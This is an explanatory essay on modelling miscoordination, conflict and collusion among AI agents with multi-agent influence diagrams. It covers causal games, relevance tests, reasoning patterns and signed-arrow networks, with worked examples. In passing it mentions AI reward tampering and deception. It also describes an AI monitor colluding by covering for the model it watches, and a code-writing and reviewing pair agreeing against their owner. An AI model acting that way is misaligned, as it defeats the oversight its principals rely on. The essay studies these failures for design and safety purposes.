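# Miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI agents as patterns in causal graphs

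## Influence diagrams with several agents, and three ways the agents can fail

A multi-agent influence diagram is a graph of a situation in which several decision-makers act and each one's result depends partly on the others. Some nodes stand for chance events, some for decisions and some for payoffs. The arrows show what affects what, and who observes what before choosing. Researchers use these diagrams to work out how rational agents would behave in a game, meaning any setting where one party's best choice depends on what others choose. The diagrams also fit a newer engineering problem. Before a company launches several AI agents together, say one that orders parts and one that schedules deliveries, it has to decide what each agent observes, what it can do and what it is rewarded for, all of which the diagram records.

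Groups of agents can fail even when each agent does its own job well. In miscoordination, agents that want the same result get in each other's way. In conflict, agents that want different results reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. In collusion, agents that ought to compete or check one another work together instead. A designer who could spot the conditions for these failures in an influence diagram could change the design while that is still easy. A hiring example introduces nearly all the concepts needed to do this.

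### A job market with five nodes

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) works through a small job market, a variation on Michael Spence's signalling game. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university and then hopes for a job at a firm. The firm prefers hard workers but leaves the choice to an automated hiring system, which receives the worker's education but not their temperament as input. A job offer is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, loses 1 from turning a hard worker away, and neither gains nor loses from turning a lazy one away.

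The diagram for this example has five nodes. The worker's temperament is a chance node, which comes with probabilities. The worker's university choice and the firm's hiring choice are decision nodes, which come without probabilities because the agent making each decision supplies them. The worker's payoff and the firm's payoff are utility nodes, each with a table of the numbers above.

An arrow's meaning depends on where it ends. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the variable at the other end. For example, the worker's payoff has arrows from temperament, education and the job offer. An arrow into a decision node is an information arrow, which means that the agent observes the variable before choosing. One such arrow runs from temperament to the university choice, and another from the university choice to the hiring choice. There is no arrow from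 temperament to the hiring choice because the hiring system doesn't observe temperament, and the game depends on that ignorance.

Another missing arrow is easier to overlook. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, points out that no arrow runs from the university choice to the firm's payoff. The firm cares whether the worker is hard-working and whether it hired them, but the degree itself has no value to it. The more common way to write down such a game, a tree that branches at every move, contains the same fact, but a reader has to find it by comparing the payoffs at the tips. The tree also needs four points for the hiring choice, plus markings to group the ones that the system cannot tell apart, while the diagram needs only one node.

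A decision rule specifies what an agent does in each situation it can observe, possibly with some randomness. The hiring system's rule is two numbers: the chance of an offer to a graduate and the chance of an offer to a non-graduate. The worker's rule is also two numbers, the chance of going to university if hard-working and the chance if lazy. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model:

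$$\Pr(\text{all variables}) = \prod_{V\ \text{not a decision}} \Pr(v \mid \text{parents of } V)\;\times \prod_{D\ \text{a decision}} \pi_D(d \mid \text{parents of } D)$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the rule at decision $D$, and the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. An agent's expected utility is the average of its total payoff under this distribution. A set of rules is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own rules.

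Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium when half of all workers are hard-working. In the first, nobody goes to university and the system hires people without degrees. In the second, lazy workers skip university, hard workers go half the time, and the system hires every graduate and four in five non-graduates. In the third, everybody goes to university and the system hires them. It would hire non-graduates at most three times in five, so even lazy workers don't risk skipping university. The worker's expected payoffs in the three kinds of equilibrium are 5, 4 and 3.5, respectively.

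When all workers make the same choice, the firm hires all of them, so it gets 3 half of the time and −2 the other half, an average of 0.5. In the mixed case, a quarter of applicants are graduates, all of them hard workers worth 3 each. The other three quarters have no degree and only one in three of them is hard-working, so the firm loses a third of a point on average whether it hires them or not. Its overall average is 0.75 minus 0.25, which is again 0.5. The firm therefore does equally well in all three equilibria, but the worker's payoff differs between them. In the worst equilibrium, people pay for degrees that carry no information for the firm. Neither side can get out of it alone, because a worker who skips university risks rejection and a firm that starts welcoming non-graduates gains nothing while there are none. The diagram does not determine which equilibrium occurs.

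A diagram can also have no equilibrium in decision rules. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game, but only if agents can randomise once, at the start, over complete plans. Decision rules randomise separately at each decision, so if an agent forgets its earlier moves or what it knew when it made them, there may be no equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues show that perfect recall, meaning that agents forget neither, guarantees an equilibrium in decision rules, and that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. Fox notes that modelling a team whose members communicate imperfectly requires forgetting, since such a team resembles a single agent that does not know at one decision what it knew at another.

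### Open and blocked paths

Even before any numbers are added, the arrows can be used to check whether learning the value of one variable could change what one should expect of another. The test, called d-separation, follows every path between the two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point, and checks whether something along the path blocks it. Fox illustrates it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causal graphs underlies the whole approach. The season affects whether a sprinkler is on and whether it rains. The sprinkler and the rain each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wet pavement tends to be slippery.

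Rain, wetness and slipperiness form a chain in which rain causes wetness and wetness causes slipperiness. Learning that it rained raises the probability that the pavement is slippery. But observing the middle variable blocks the chain, so someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from the weather.

The season is a common cause of the sprinkler and the rain, with an arrow to each, so the three form a fork. If people run the sprinkler mostly in dry months, a running sprinkler is a sign that rain is unlikely, although neither affects the other. If we know the season, the sprinkler gives no further information about the rain, so observing the middle of a fork blocks it too.

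The arrows from the sprinkler and the rain meet at the wet pavement, which makes it a collider. A collider blocks the path between its causes until it, or anything downstream of it, such as a slippery pavement, is observed. Suppose we know the season and find the pavement wet. If we then learn that the sprinkler was off, rain becomes much more likely, because one of the two explanations has been ruled out.

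Two variables are d-separated, given some observations, if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent given those observations, whatever the model's parameters. If a path is open, the variables depend on each other under at least one choice of parameters, but may be independent under others. An open path therefore shows only that a dependence is possible, which limits what the graph alone can tell us about failures.

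The job market has an example of each. Temperament and the hiring choice are d-separated given the worker's education, because education blocks the chain between them and the other paths are blocked at payoffs that nobody has observed. A graduate with an offer is therefore as likely to be hard-working as any other graduate, whatever rules the two agents adopt. Observing the firm's payoff as well opens a collider, so temperament and the hiring choice could become dependent. With these numbers they remain independent, because each of the four possible payoffs (3, −2, −1 and 0) determines both the temperament and the hiring choice.

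### Forcing a variable, and rules that respond

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, which is different from observing its value. You can infer something about the season from finding a sprinkler on, but not from turning it on yourself, though the pavement gets wet either way. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. Softer interventions change how a variable responds to its parents instead of fixing its value, and they may add arrows as well as remove them. The graph gives correct predictions for either kind of intervention only if its arrows represent causes and not merely correlations.

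In the job market equilibrium where only hard workers go to university, a worker observed at university has an expected payoff of 4. A worker picked at random and forced to go has an expected payoff of 3.5, because half of those sent are lazy, and university lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 2 instead of 1. This assumes that the hiring system still hires every graduate.

As that assumption suggests, agents can respond to an intervention if they learn of it in time, which ordinary causal graphs don't need to represent. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, whatever their temperament. If the hiring system keeps its rule from the same equilibrium, the worker's expected payoff is 3.75, the average of 3.5 for those who go and 4 for those who don't. If the firm learns of the lottery first, it can reset the system to hire everyone, which is the best rule once a degree no longer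 indicates anything about temperament. The expected payoff is then 4.25, the figure that Hammond and colleagues report. The lottery is the same in both cases, so the half-point difference comes from the change in the hiring rule, which the five-node diagram has no way to show.

A mechanised diagram adds a node for each decision rule and a node for the parameters of each other variable, such as the share of hard workers or a payoff table. An arrow runs from each of these nodes to the variable it governs. The diagram also has arrows into each decision-rule node from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing that rule. For example, an arrow runs from the share of hard workers to the hiring rule. If education reveals nothing, hiring is worthwhile only when more than a third of workers are hard-working, so the best rule changes at that threshold.

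Arrows also join the two decision rules in both directions. The worker's best rule depends on how the system treats graduates. The system's best rule depends on which workers go to university, because that determines how reliably a degree indicates hard work, even though the firm gains nothing from the degree itself. In the original diagram, the only arrow between the two decisions runs from the worker's to the firm's, and an arrow back would create a cycle, which that graph may not contain. The rules have their own nodes because dependence between them can be cyclic. A test for strategic relevance uses the graph alone to determine which decision rules depend on which others.

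Hammond and colleagues also attach to each rule an assumption about how the agent chooses it. In their worked examples, every agent plays a best response to the others, but the same format also allows agents that settle for a good enough result or act at random. This assumption needs particular attention for AI agents, because training produces their decision rules and nothing guarantees that those rules are best responses.

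### From one decision-maker to causal games

An influence diagram is a probability graph with added decision and payoff nodes, and the first ones had a single decision-maker. In 2003 Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to several agents, mainly to write games down compactly and solve them faster. In 2023 Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games, which are Koller and Milch's diagrams with the added requirement that the arrows represent causes whatever decision rules the agents adopt.

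Accounts differ slightly on how causal Koller and Milch's 2003 diagrams were. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits them with the first synthesis of Pearl's causality and game theory. Hammond and colleagues place the diagrams lower in Pearl's causal hierarchy, because the arrows between chance nodes may represent only correlation. The stricter reading is the better one for a planned AI system, because the designer wants to know the effects of interventions such as removing a message channel or changing a payoff.

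The theory is much more developed than its applications. Researchers have used these diagrams and their single-agent versions to analyse deception and reward tampering, in which an AI system alters its own reward. But Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, judge that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited. They cite studies in which researchers avoid causal and game-theoretic models because they find the models hard to understand and implement.

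### Two questions that sort the failures

A diagram with its numbers filled in predicts what agents might do. Whether that behavior counts as a failure depends on what the agents want and on what people want from them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation with the same lead author as the causal-games paper. It sorts failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, different but overlapping, or completely opposed, and by whether cooperation between them is wanted.

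Miscoordination is the extent to which agents with identical objectives fall short of their best joint result, in a setting where cooperation is wanted. Agents have identical objectives only if they rank all outcomes alike, so two agents who each want to win the same prize do not qualify. Team-mates who care only about whether the team wins do qualify, but human team-mates seldom meet this condition, since each may also care about who scores. AI agents can meet it easily, because a single principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts) can give several of them exactly the same goal.

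Conflict involves agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome in such a setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could gain without another losing. They say that this is broader than the usual meaning of the word. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also a fishery that everyone depletes.

By this definition the job market contains conflict, although nobody in it is hostile. The equilibrium without university gives the worker 5 and the firm 0.5. The other two equilibria give the firm the same and the worker less, so both are off the frontier. All three come from the same arrows and payoffs, so a diagram can permit conflict without making it inevitable. The frontier also contains more than one outcome. If only hard workers went to university and the system hired only graduates, the worker would average 2 and the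 firm 1.5, which is also on the frontier. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because a lazy worker could then get 3 by enrolling.

The cases where cooperation is wanted exclude agents with completely opposed objectives. One such agent's gain is always another's loss, so they have no joint gain to miss.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation at the expense of a principal or a third party. In economics and law the word usually implies secrecy and a broken rule, as when firms quietly agree to keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues use a looser definition for AI. A simple trading algorithm may have nothing that could be called an intention to collude, and existing law may not cover what it does. The usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion depends on whether the parties communicate, and it may not apply to agents that communicate in ways people do not. Agents whose interests already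 match can also collude if they jointly pursue something their principal did not want, as an AI monitor would if it covered for the model it watches.

Advances in AI capabilities may also affect the failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion arise from a tension between what the agents want and what would be good for others, and more capable agents could make these failures worse.

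Alongside the failures, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to them:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections has large effects on the group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops;
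- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and vulnerabilities that arise only when there are several agents.

They describe these factors as largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. The same missing information can produce miscoordination among agents that share a goal and conflict among agents with different goals, so finding a risk factor in a design does not show which failure to expect. Some of the factors have a direct counterpart in a diagram. An information asymmetry, for example, is an information arrow that one agent has and another lacks. Selection pressures and destabilising dynamics are harder to represent because they work through repeated rounds of training and adaptation, and a diagram of a single round omits them unless the designer adds nodes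 for the later rounds.

The three failures are defined by different parts of the diagram. In miscoordination, the agents' utility nodes rank the outcomes in the same order, but their decision rules fall short of the best joint set. Only the numbers in the utility nodes can establish that the rankings match. Conflict involves separate utility nodes and at least one decision that affects another agent's payoff, as the hiring choice affects the worker's. Locating the frontier also requires numbers. Collusion involves a path, through a message or a common cause, that can correlate the agents' decisions, and the utility node of whoever is harmed. It also depends on somebody's judgement that these agents ought not to cooperate, which the diagram does not represent.

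## What the arrows show about who depends on whom, and what they leave open

Exact tests can determine from a diagram's arrows, without probabilities or payoffs, whether one agent's best rule could depend on another's and by what routes an agent could gain from a decision. The tests can't determine whether or how the agents will fail, because very different games can share the same arrows.

### Strategic relevance

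*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduces strategic relevance with a story about two neighbours. Alice wants to build a patio with a view of the ocean, but a tree in Bob's yard is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely that the tree will die over the winter. To decide whether poison is worth the trouble, Alice needs to know what Bob would do about a sick tree, so Bob's decision rule is relevant to hers. Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice is to poison trees, because once he sees that the tree is sick, its chance of survival doesn't depend on what made it sick.

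In general, one decision rule is relevant to another if changing the first can turn a best choice of the second into one that is no longer best. Nobody has to try out every pair of rules to find this out, because Koller and Milch give a test on the graph. To check whether the rule at a decision $D'$ is relevant to the rule at a decision $D$:

1. Add a new parent to $D'$, which stands for the choice of a rule there.
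2. Treat $D$ itself, and everything the agent sees before choosing $D$, as observed.
3. Look for an open path from the new parent to any of the agent's own payoffs that lie downstream of $D$.

The rule at $D'$ is relevant if there is such a path. In symbols, the condition is

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp \mathbf{U}_D \mid D, \mathrm{Pa}_D$$

where $\Pi_{D'}$ is the new parent, $\mathbf{U}_D$ is the set of the agent's payoffs downstream of $D$, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes, and the crossed-out symbol means "not d-separated". The agent's other payoffs drop out because nothing it does at $D$ can change them. The agent's action and observations count as known because it picks the best action separately for each situation it might see. An open path then means that the other agent's rule could still change the payoff to expect. In Bob's case, the only route from Alice's rule to the death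 of his tree runs through the tree's sickness, which he observes, so the path is blocked.

If no path is open, the rule at $D'$ is irrelevant whatever the numbers are. If a path is open, Koller and Milch prove only that some set of numbers on the same graph makes the rule relevant, so it may still be irrelevant under the numbers in a particular design. The test is fast, since the time to check every pair of decisions grows with the square of the number of nodes.

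The results make up a relevance graph, which has one node for each decision rule and an arrow from each rule to every rule it is relevant to. (Some papers draw these arrows the other way round.)

When two agents choose at the same time and each decision has an arrow to both payoffs, each agent needs the other's decision rule to work out its own. The relevance graph shows this as a loop. To test whether agent 2's rule is relevant to agent 1's, we add a parent to agent 2's decision. The path from the new parent runs through agent 2's decision to agent 1's payoff, and it is open because agent 1 doesn't observe that decision. Agent 2's rule is therefore relevant to agent 1's, and the same argument works in the other direction.

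If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before making its own, the graph gains one information arrow. Every path from agent 1's rule to agent 2's payoff passes through agent 1's choice. Agent 2 observes that choice, which blocks all of these paths, so agent 1's rule is no longer relevant to agent 2. Agent 2's rule still matters to agent 1, because agent 1 moves before seeing the response. Only one arrow between the rules remains, from agent 2's to agent 1's, so we can solve the game backwards. We find agent 2's best response to each possible choice, treat agent 2 as a chance node that responds this way, and then find agent 1's best choice.

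*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes two self-driving taxis from rival companies that choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. Guests at the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. Leaving aside randomised rules, the game has three equilibria, and solving backwards keeps only one. In one of the discarded equilibria, the second taxi's rule is to park at the expensive hotel whatever the first does, so the first goes to the cheap one. The rule would be a bad one to follow if the first taxi did take the expensive hotel, because the second would earn 2 by joining it and 3 by going next door. The second taxi loses nothing by having this rule in the equilibrium, because the first taxi never takes the expensive hotel.

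Whether the loop disappears therefore depends on how good we expect the rules to be. Koller and Milch's test assumes that each agent chooses well in every situation it could observe, including those that never occur. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues also give a test for agents that only need to choose well in situations that do occur. Under that weaker standard, another agent's rule is also relevant if it can affect what the agent observes. The first taxi's rule affects what the second taxi observes, so the loop comes back. Trained AI agents may be closer to the weaker standard, since they get little practice responding to things their partners never do.

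Even when an agent sees another agent's choice, its best rule can still depend on the other's rule if something that influenced the choice stays hidden. In the job market, the hiring system sees the worker's university choice but not the worker's temperament. If we add a parent to the university choice, that choice becomes a collider between the new parent and temperament. The system observes the collider, which opens the path, and temperament leads on to the firm's payoff. So the worker's rule is relevant to the hiring rule. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet.

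Simultaneous choices don't always produce a loop. If agent 1's payoff doesn't depend on what agent 2 does, agent 1 can choose without knowing agent 2's rule, and agent 2 can then respond to agent 1's rule.

A large design will usually have some loops and some one-way dependence. Rules that depend on one another in a loop have to be solved together as a group. If we shrink each group to a single node, the resulting graph has no loops, so we can solve the groups one at a time, working backwards. Hammond and colleagues' open-source software does this and passes each group to a general game solver. The computation needed to solve a group can grow exponentially with the number of decisions and observations in it, so a design that splits into small groups is much easier to analyse.

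### Four reasons to care about a decision

The relevance graph shows which rules interact, but not what an agent could gain from its choice. Pfeffer and Gal's *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (2007) identifies four "reasoning patterns" and proves that, under an assumption about the agents' strategies, they cover every case in which an agent cares what it chooses. Each pattern can occur only if the causal graph contains particular paths.

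*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a two-round contracting game that contains all four patterns. An employer offers a price for a task, and a contractor chooses how much effort to make. Good contractors prefer high effort and bad ones prefer low effort, but the employer can't see which type it has hired. The result of the first task changes the contractor's reputation, and the employer then offers a price for a second task.

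The simplest pattern is direct effect, which requires a directed path from an agent's decision to its own payoff that doesn't pass through anyone else's decision. Every decision in the contracting game has such a path, because the employer pays the price it offers and the contractor bears the cost of its own effort.

For agent A to manipulate agent B, A's decision must lead to B's decision, and B's decision must lead to A's payoff. A's decision must also lead to B's payoff by a route that doesn't pass through B's decision, so that A can change what B wants to do. The employer manipulates the contractor in this sense by offering a higher price, which makes high effort more attractive. A bad contractor can also manipulate the employer by working hard on the first task, so that the employer trusts it and offers more for the second.

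In signalling, A knows something that B would like to know. As with manipulation, A's decision must lead to B's, and B's decision must lead to A's payoff. What A knows must also matter to A's own payoff and be connected to B's payoff by a path that B's other observations don't block. A good contractor signals its type through its effort on the first task. The worker in the job market also signals, because temperament affects both the cost of university and the worker's value to the firm. But the worker can't manipulate the firm, because every path from the university choice to the firm's payoff goes through the hiring decision.

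An agent can also reveal or deny information that it doesn't have. A's decision must again lead to B's, and B's to A's payoff. But this time A's decision and a hidden variable both feed into something that B observes. That makes the observation a collider, and A's choice affects how much B can learn from it. In the first round, the employer could offer so much that every contractor works hard, but it would then learn little about which type it has hired. A moderate offer risks a worse result on the first task and tells the employer more before it makes its second offer. (Here A and B are the same employer at two different times.)

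A designer can use these patterns to find motives that nobody intended. For example, if an ordering agent's decisions reach a scheduling agent's reward, the designer can check whether the other two paths needed for manipulation are also there. As with relevance, a pattern only shows that a motive is possible. Pfeffer and Gal prove that whenever one of the four patterns holds, there is some set of numbers for which the agent cares about the decision.

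### Simplifying a diagram, and what the simplification assumes

If a decision takes part in none of the patterns, the theorem implies that its agent expects the same payoff from every action, whatever it has observed, so the decision can be removed from the analysis. Antos and Pfeffer use this in a two-phase algorithm. The first phase checks every decision for the four patterns. If a decision has none, the algorithm replaces it with a chance node that picks an action at random, deletes the arrows into it, and rechecks the other decisions, because they may have depended on it. The second phase uses a method from Milch and Koller's *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2008) to delete information arrows that the observing agent can safely ignore. The two phases alternate until neither changes anything, and the order in which the algorithm checks the decisions doesn't affect the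 result.

The running time is at most on the order of $D^2N^2E$, where $D$ is the number of decisions, $N$ the number of nodes and $E$ the number of arrows. For a design with 10 decisions, 50 nodes and 100 arrows, that is about 25 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for every game, so simplifying first can save a lot of computation.

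Antos and Pfeffer's example is a card game. Player A sees a card that is high, medium or low and tells player B which it is, but may lie. B wins \$10 for guessing the card correctly. A gets \$10, \$5 or \$2 if B guesses high, medium or low, whatever the card is. A third player, C, also sees the card and wins \$10 for predicting B's guess. B sees C's prediction before guessing.

A always wants B to guess high, so A has no reason to tell the truth and B has no reason to listen. C's payoff doesn't depend on the card either, only on B's guess. The algorithm replaces A's decision with a random one and removes all the information arrows. This turns one game tree with 27 end points into two with 9 each. With ten players like C, the original tree would have 531,441 end points, and the simplified trees would have 99 in total.

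But the simplification can lose equilibria. Suppose that the three cards are equally likely, C always names the card it sees, and B copies C. B then wins every time, and so does C, because B's guess always matches C's prediction. No player can do better by changing its own rule alone, so this is an equilibrium of the original game. In the simplified game, B has to guess blindly and is right only a third of the time. Antos and Pfeffer prove that every equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original if the removed decisions are made at random, but the card game shows that the original can have others.

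The missing equilibrium violates the assumption behind the theorem. Pfeffer and Gal assume "well-distinguishing" strategies, in which an agent acts differently in two situations only if the difference matters to it. C would win whatever it named, so the assumption rules out C telling the truth just because it can. They show that every game has at least one equilibrium that satisfies the assumption. Antos and Pfeffer consider the assumption reasonable for computational agents but aren't sure that it holds for people, who may respond to signals that don't affect their payoffs.

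The assumption also seems doubtful for today's AI agents. A language model trained to be helpful may well pass on information even when its reward in the current task doesn't depend on doing so. An information arrow that the algorithm deletes could therefore still carry information in the running system, so a search for unwanted channels between agents should cover the original diagram as well as the simplified one.

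The algorithm can also make the opposite error. Because it ignores the numbers, it can keep a pattern that they rule out. For example, an agent might be in a position to signal but have one action that is best whatever it knows, so the other agent learns nothing from its choice. In a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, a rational agent has no reason to signal anything useful, and the other has no reason to believe its signals. Antos and Pfeffer also say that the algorithm doesn't measure how much a pattern is worth to the agent, and that they don't know how much the algorithm would simplify a typical game.

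### Two payoff tables on one graph

Return to the graph with two simultaneous decisions, each with an arrow to both payoffs. Suppose that each agent chooses either "high" or "low". The following payoffs give two different games on this graph, with agent 1's payoff first:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Matching game | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| High | Low | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Low | High | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
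| Low | Low | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the matching game, the agents might be two robots that each choose a high or low radio channel and can talk to each other only if they pick the same one. They want the same thing, so if they fail to match, it is miscoordination. Both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each robot tosses a coin, so they match only half the time and get an average payoff of 0.5.

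The other game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by choosing low whatever the other does: it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other chooses high, and 1 instead of 0 if the other chooses low. The only equilibrium is for both to choose low and get 1, although both would get 3 if they chose high. This outcome is off the Pareto frontier and the agents' objectives differ, so it is conflict.

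The tests on the graph give the same results for both games. Both have the same loop in the relevance graph, and in both each decision has a direct effect and no other pattern. In the matching game, an agent needs to know what the other will do, but in the dilemma, low is best regardless, so with these numbers neither rule is relevant to the other. The test still gives a loop because it covers all the numbers that the graph could carry.

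A change to the graph can also fix one game and not the other. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice in the matching game, agent 2 can copy it, and both get 1 every time. In the dilemma, agent 2 chooses low whatever it sees, so agent 1 also chooses low and they still get 1 each. The extra information arrow removes the loop in both games, but it helps only in the matching game, where the agents already want the same outcome.

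Other payoffs on the same graph give other games. Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper describes one in which two governments' algorithms decide whether to launch a cyber-attack. An attacker never gains much, but a country that is attacked and doesn't attack back suffers a lot of damage. Both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. The peaceful equilibrium is fragile because attacking is never worse for a government than holding back, and is better if the other side attacks. Even a tiny chance that the other side attacks by mistake therefore makes attacking the better choice. Peace is an equilibrium in this game, unlike in the dilemma, but a designer who saw only the arrows couldn't tell the two games apart.

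### Adding the people who pay

The dilemma has another reading in which the diagnosis is reversed. Suppose the two agents are sellers who each set a high or a low price. If both price high, they share the market at a good profit and get 3 each. If one undercuts the other, it takes all the customers and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both price low, they get 1 each. This is still the same dilemma, and the low prices are a failure from the sellers' point of view.

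We can also add a utility node for the customers, with an arrow from each seller's decision. The customers' payoff is −6 if both sellers price high, −4 if one does, and 0 if neither does. If all the payoffs are in the same units, the total for everyone is 0 when both price high, 1 when only one does, and 2 when both price low. Both sellers pricing low, which looked like a failure to cooperate, is now the best outcome overall, and cooperating to price high would be collusion.

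The customers' node doesn't affect the relevance graph or the reasoning patterns, since customers make no decisions in this diagram and both tests use only the payoffs of agents that do. Hammond and colleagues extend the relevance test from decision rules to the numbers at any other node. The extended test shows that no change to the customers' payoffs can affect either seller's best price, so the sellers have no reason to take the customers into account unless someone changes the sellers' own payoffs.

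The Pareto frontier doesn't determine which outcome to prevent either. Both sellers pricing low is off the frontier when only their payoffs count, but all four outcomes are on it when the customers count too, because any change that helps one of the three parties hurts another. Somebody has to decide that high prices should be prevented. In a single round, these sellers wouldn't both price high anyway, because pricing low is always better for each of them, though repeated pricing can change that.

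The same applies to the matching game. The owner of two robots wants them to agree on a radio channel. But if the two agents were a program that writes code and another that reviews it, and both were rewarded whenever they agreed, their perfect coordination could be a serious problem for the owner.

So a diagram needs at least three labels before anyone can say which failure it allows:

- which agents have identical payoffs, which separates the matching game from the dilemma;
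- the direction of each effect, meaning whether an agent's action helps or harms each party whose payoff it reaches;
- the payoff of the principal or third party, without which successful cooperation and collusion look the same.

In the 2021 paper, a "diagram" is the graph alone and a "model" is the graph with all its numbers. A graph with labels falls between the two. It can show that a higher price is bad for customers, which a designer often knows long before knowing how bad it is.

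### Arrows with signs

Michael Wellman's qualitative probabilistic networks, which date from 1990, are one way to record the direction of effects. Each arrow has a plus, a minus or a question mark in place of a full table of probabilities. A plus from $X$ to $Z$ means that raising $X$ makes higher values of $Z$ more likely, whatever the values of $Z$'s other parents. Liu and Wellman (1998), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give the exact condition:

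$$x_i \le x_j \;\Rightarrow\; F(z \mid x_j, y) \le F(z \mid x_i, y)\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } y$$

Here $F(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$ when $X = x$ and the other parents have the values $y$. For a minus sign the inequality is reversed, and a question mark means that the sign is unclear.

Signs multiply along a path, so two negative arrows produce a positive effect. If two paths between the same variables have opposite signs, the sign of the overall effect is ambiguous without more information.

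Signs can be enough to work out some fairly subtle behaviour. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2011) puts them on a multi-agent diagram of an auction in which two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays what they bid. Each bidder has private information about what the item is worth, and its value to each depends on a common state, such as whether an antique is genuine. A higher value raises a bidder's payoff, and a higher bid lowers it but makes winning more likely. The effect of winning on payoff gets a question mark, because the item may be worth less than the bid.

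The diagram also marks a "synergy" between value and winning, meaning that a bidder gains more from winning a more valuable item. Wellman and colleagues derive from these marks alone that a bidder with better news about the item should bid more. They also derive the winner's curse, which is that winning is bad news about the item's value. A bidder is more likely to win if the rival bid low, a low bid suggests that the rival had bad news, and that news suggests that the antique is a fake. The path from winning back to the bidder's own value has one minus and otherwise only pluses, so its sign is negative. If the bidders' values had no common state, this path would be broken and there would be no curse.

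The two sellers are an easier case. If "high" is the higher value of each price decision, then each seller's decision has a minus arrow to its own payoff, because undercutting always earns the seller more. It has a plus arrow to the other seller's payoff and a minus arrow to the customers' payoff. Each seller would like the other to raise its price but doesn't want to raise its own, and the customers want neither to. Without the customers' node, a designer would see only two agents that fail to help each other.

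In the matching game, both arrows into each payoff get a question mark, since choosing high helps if the other robot chooses high and hurts if it doesn't. *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2003) deals with such cases by adding a sign that holds only in the network's current state. If the other robot chooses the high channel with probability $q$, choosing high gives an average payoff of $q$ and choosing low gives $1-q$. So the current sign is positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The sign can flip if the other robot's rule changes, so the designer would have to check it again after any retraining.

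Signs have limits even when all of them are clear. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (2022) concerns errors that can arise when variables have more than two values, as real prices do. More basically, signs don't show the size of an effect. Suppose two sellers who both price high get only 0.5 each instead of 3, and a seller who undercuts the other gets 2 instead of 5. Every sign is the same as before. But both pricing low still gives them 1 each, which is now better for both than both pricing high, so they no longer have a dilemma or any reason to collude.

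## Miscoordination: one shared payoff and a missing signal or convention

When agents have the same payoff, their incentives can't cause a failure. The best joint set of rules is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help them all. If the agents still do worse than this, either one of them lacks information it needs, or they have adopted rules that don't fit together. These problems appear in different places in the diagram and need different repairs, though people may describe both as a missing coordination signal.

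### An agent that can't see what it needs

Suppose a machine is in state A or B with equal probability, and two agents each choose a setting, A or B. They earn a shared payoff of 1 if both settings match the state, and 0 otherwise. Only agent 1 can see the state.

Agent 1 can match the state every time. Agent 2's choice can't depend on the state, so it matches half the time whatever rule it uses, and the pair's best expected payoff is 0.5. If we add an information arrow from the state to agent 2's decision, both agents can always match, and the best expected payoff rises to 1. The arrow's value of information is the increase in the best expected payoff from adding it, which here is 0.5.

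The value of one arrow can depend on which others are present. If neither agent sees the state, they do best by both choosing A, which earns 0.5. Showing the state to agent 1 alone leaves the payoff at 0.5, so the arrow to agent 1 is worth nothing unless agent 2 has one too. A designer who tested each arrow on its own would wrongly conclude that neither agent needs to see the state.

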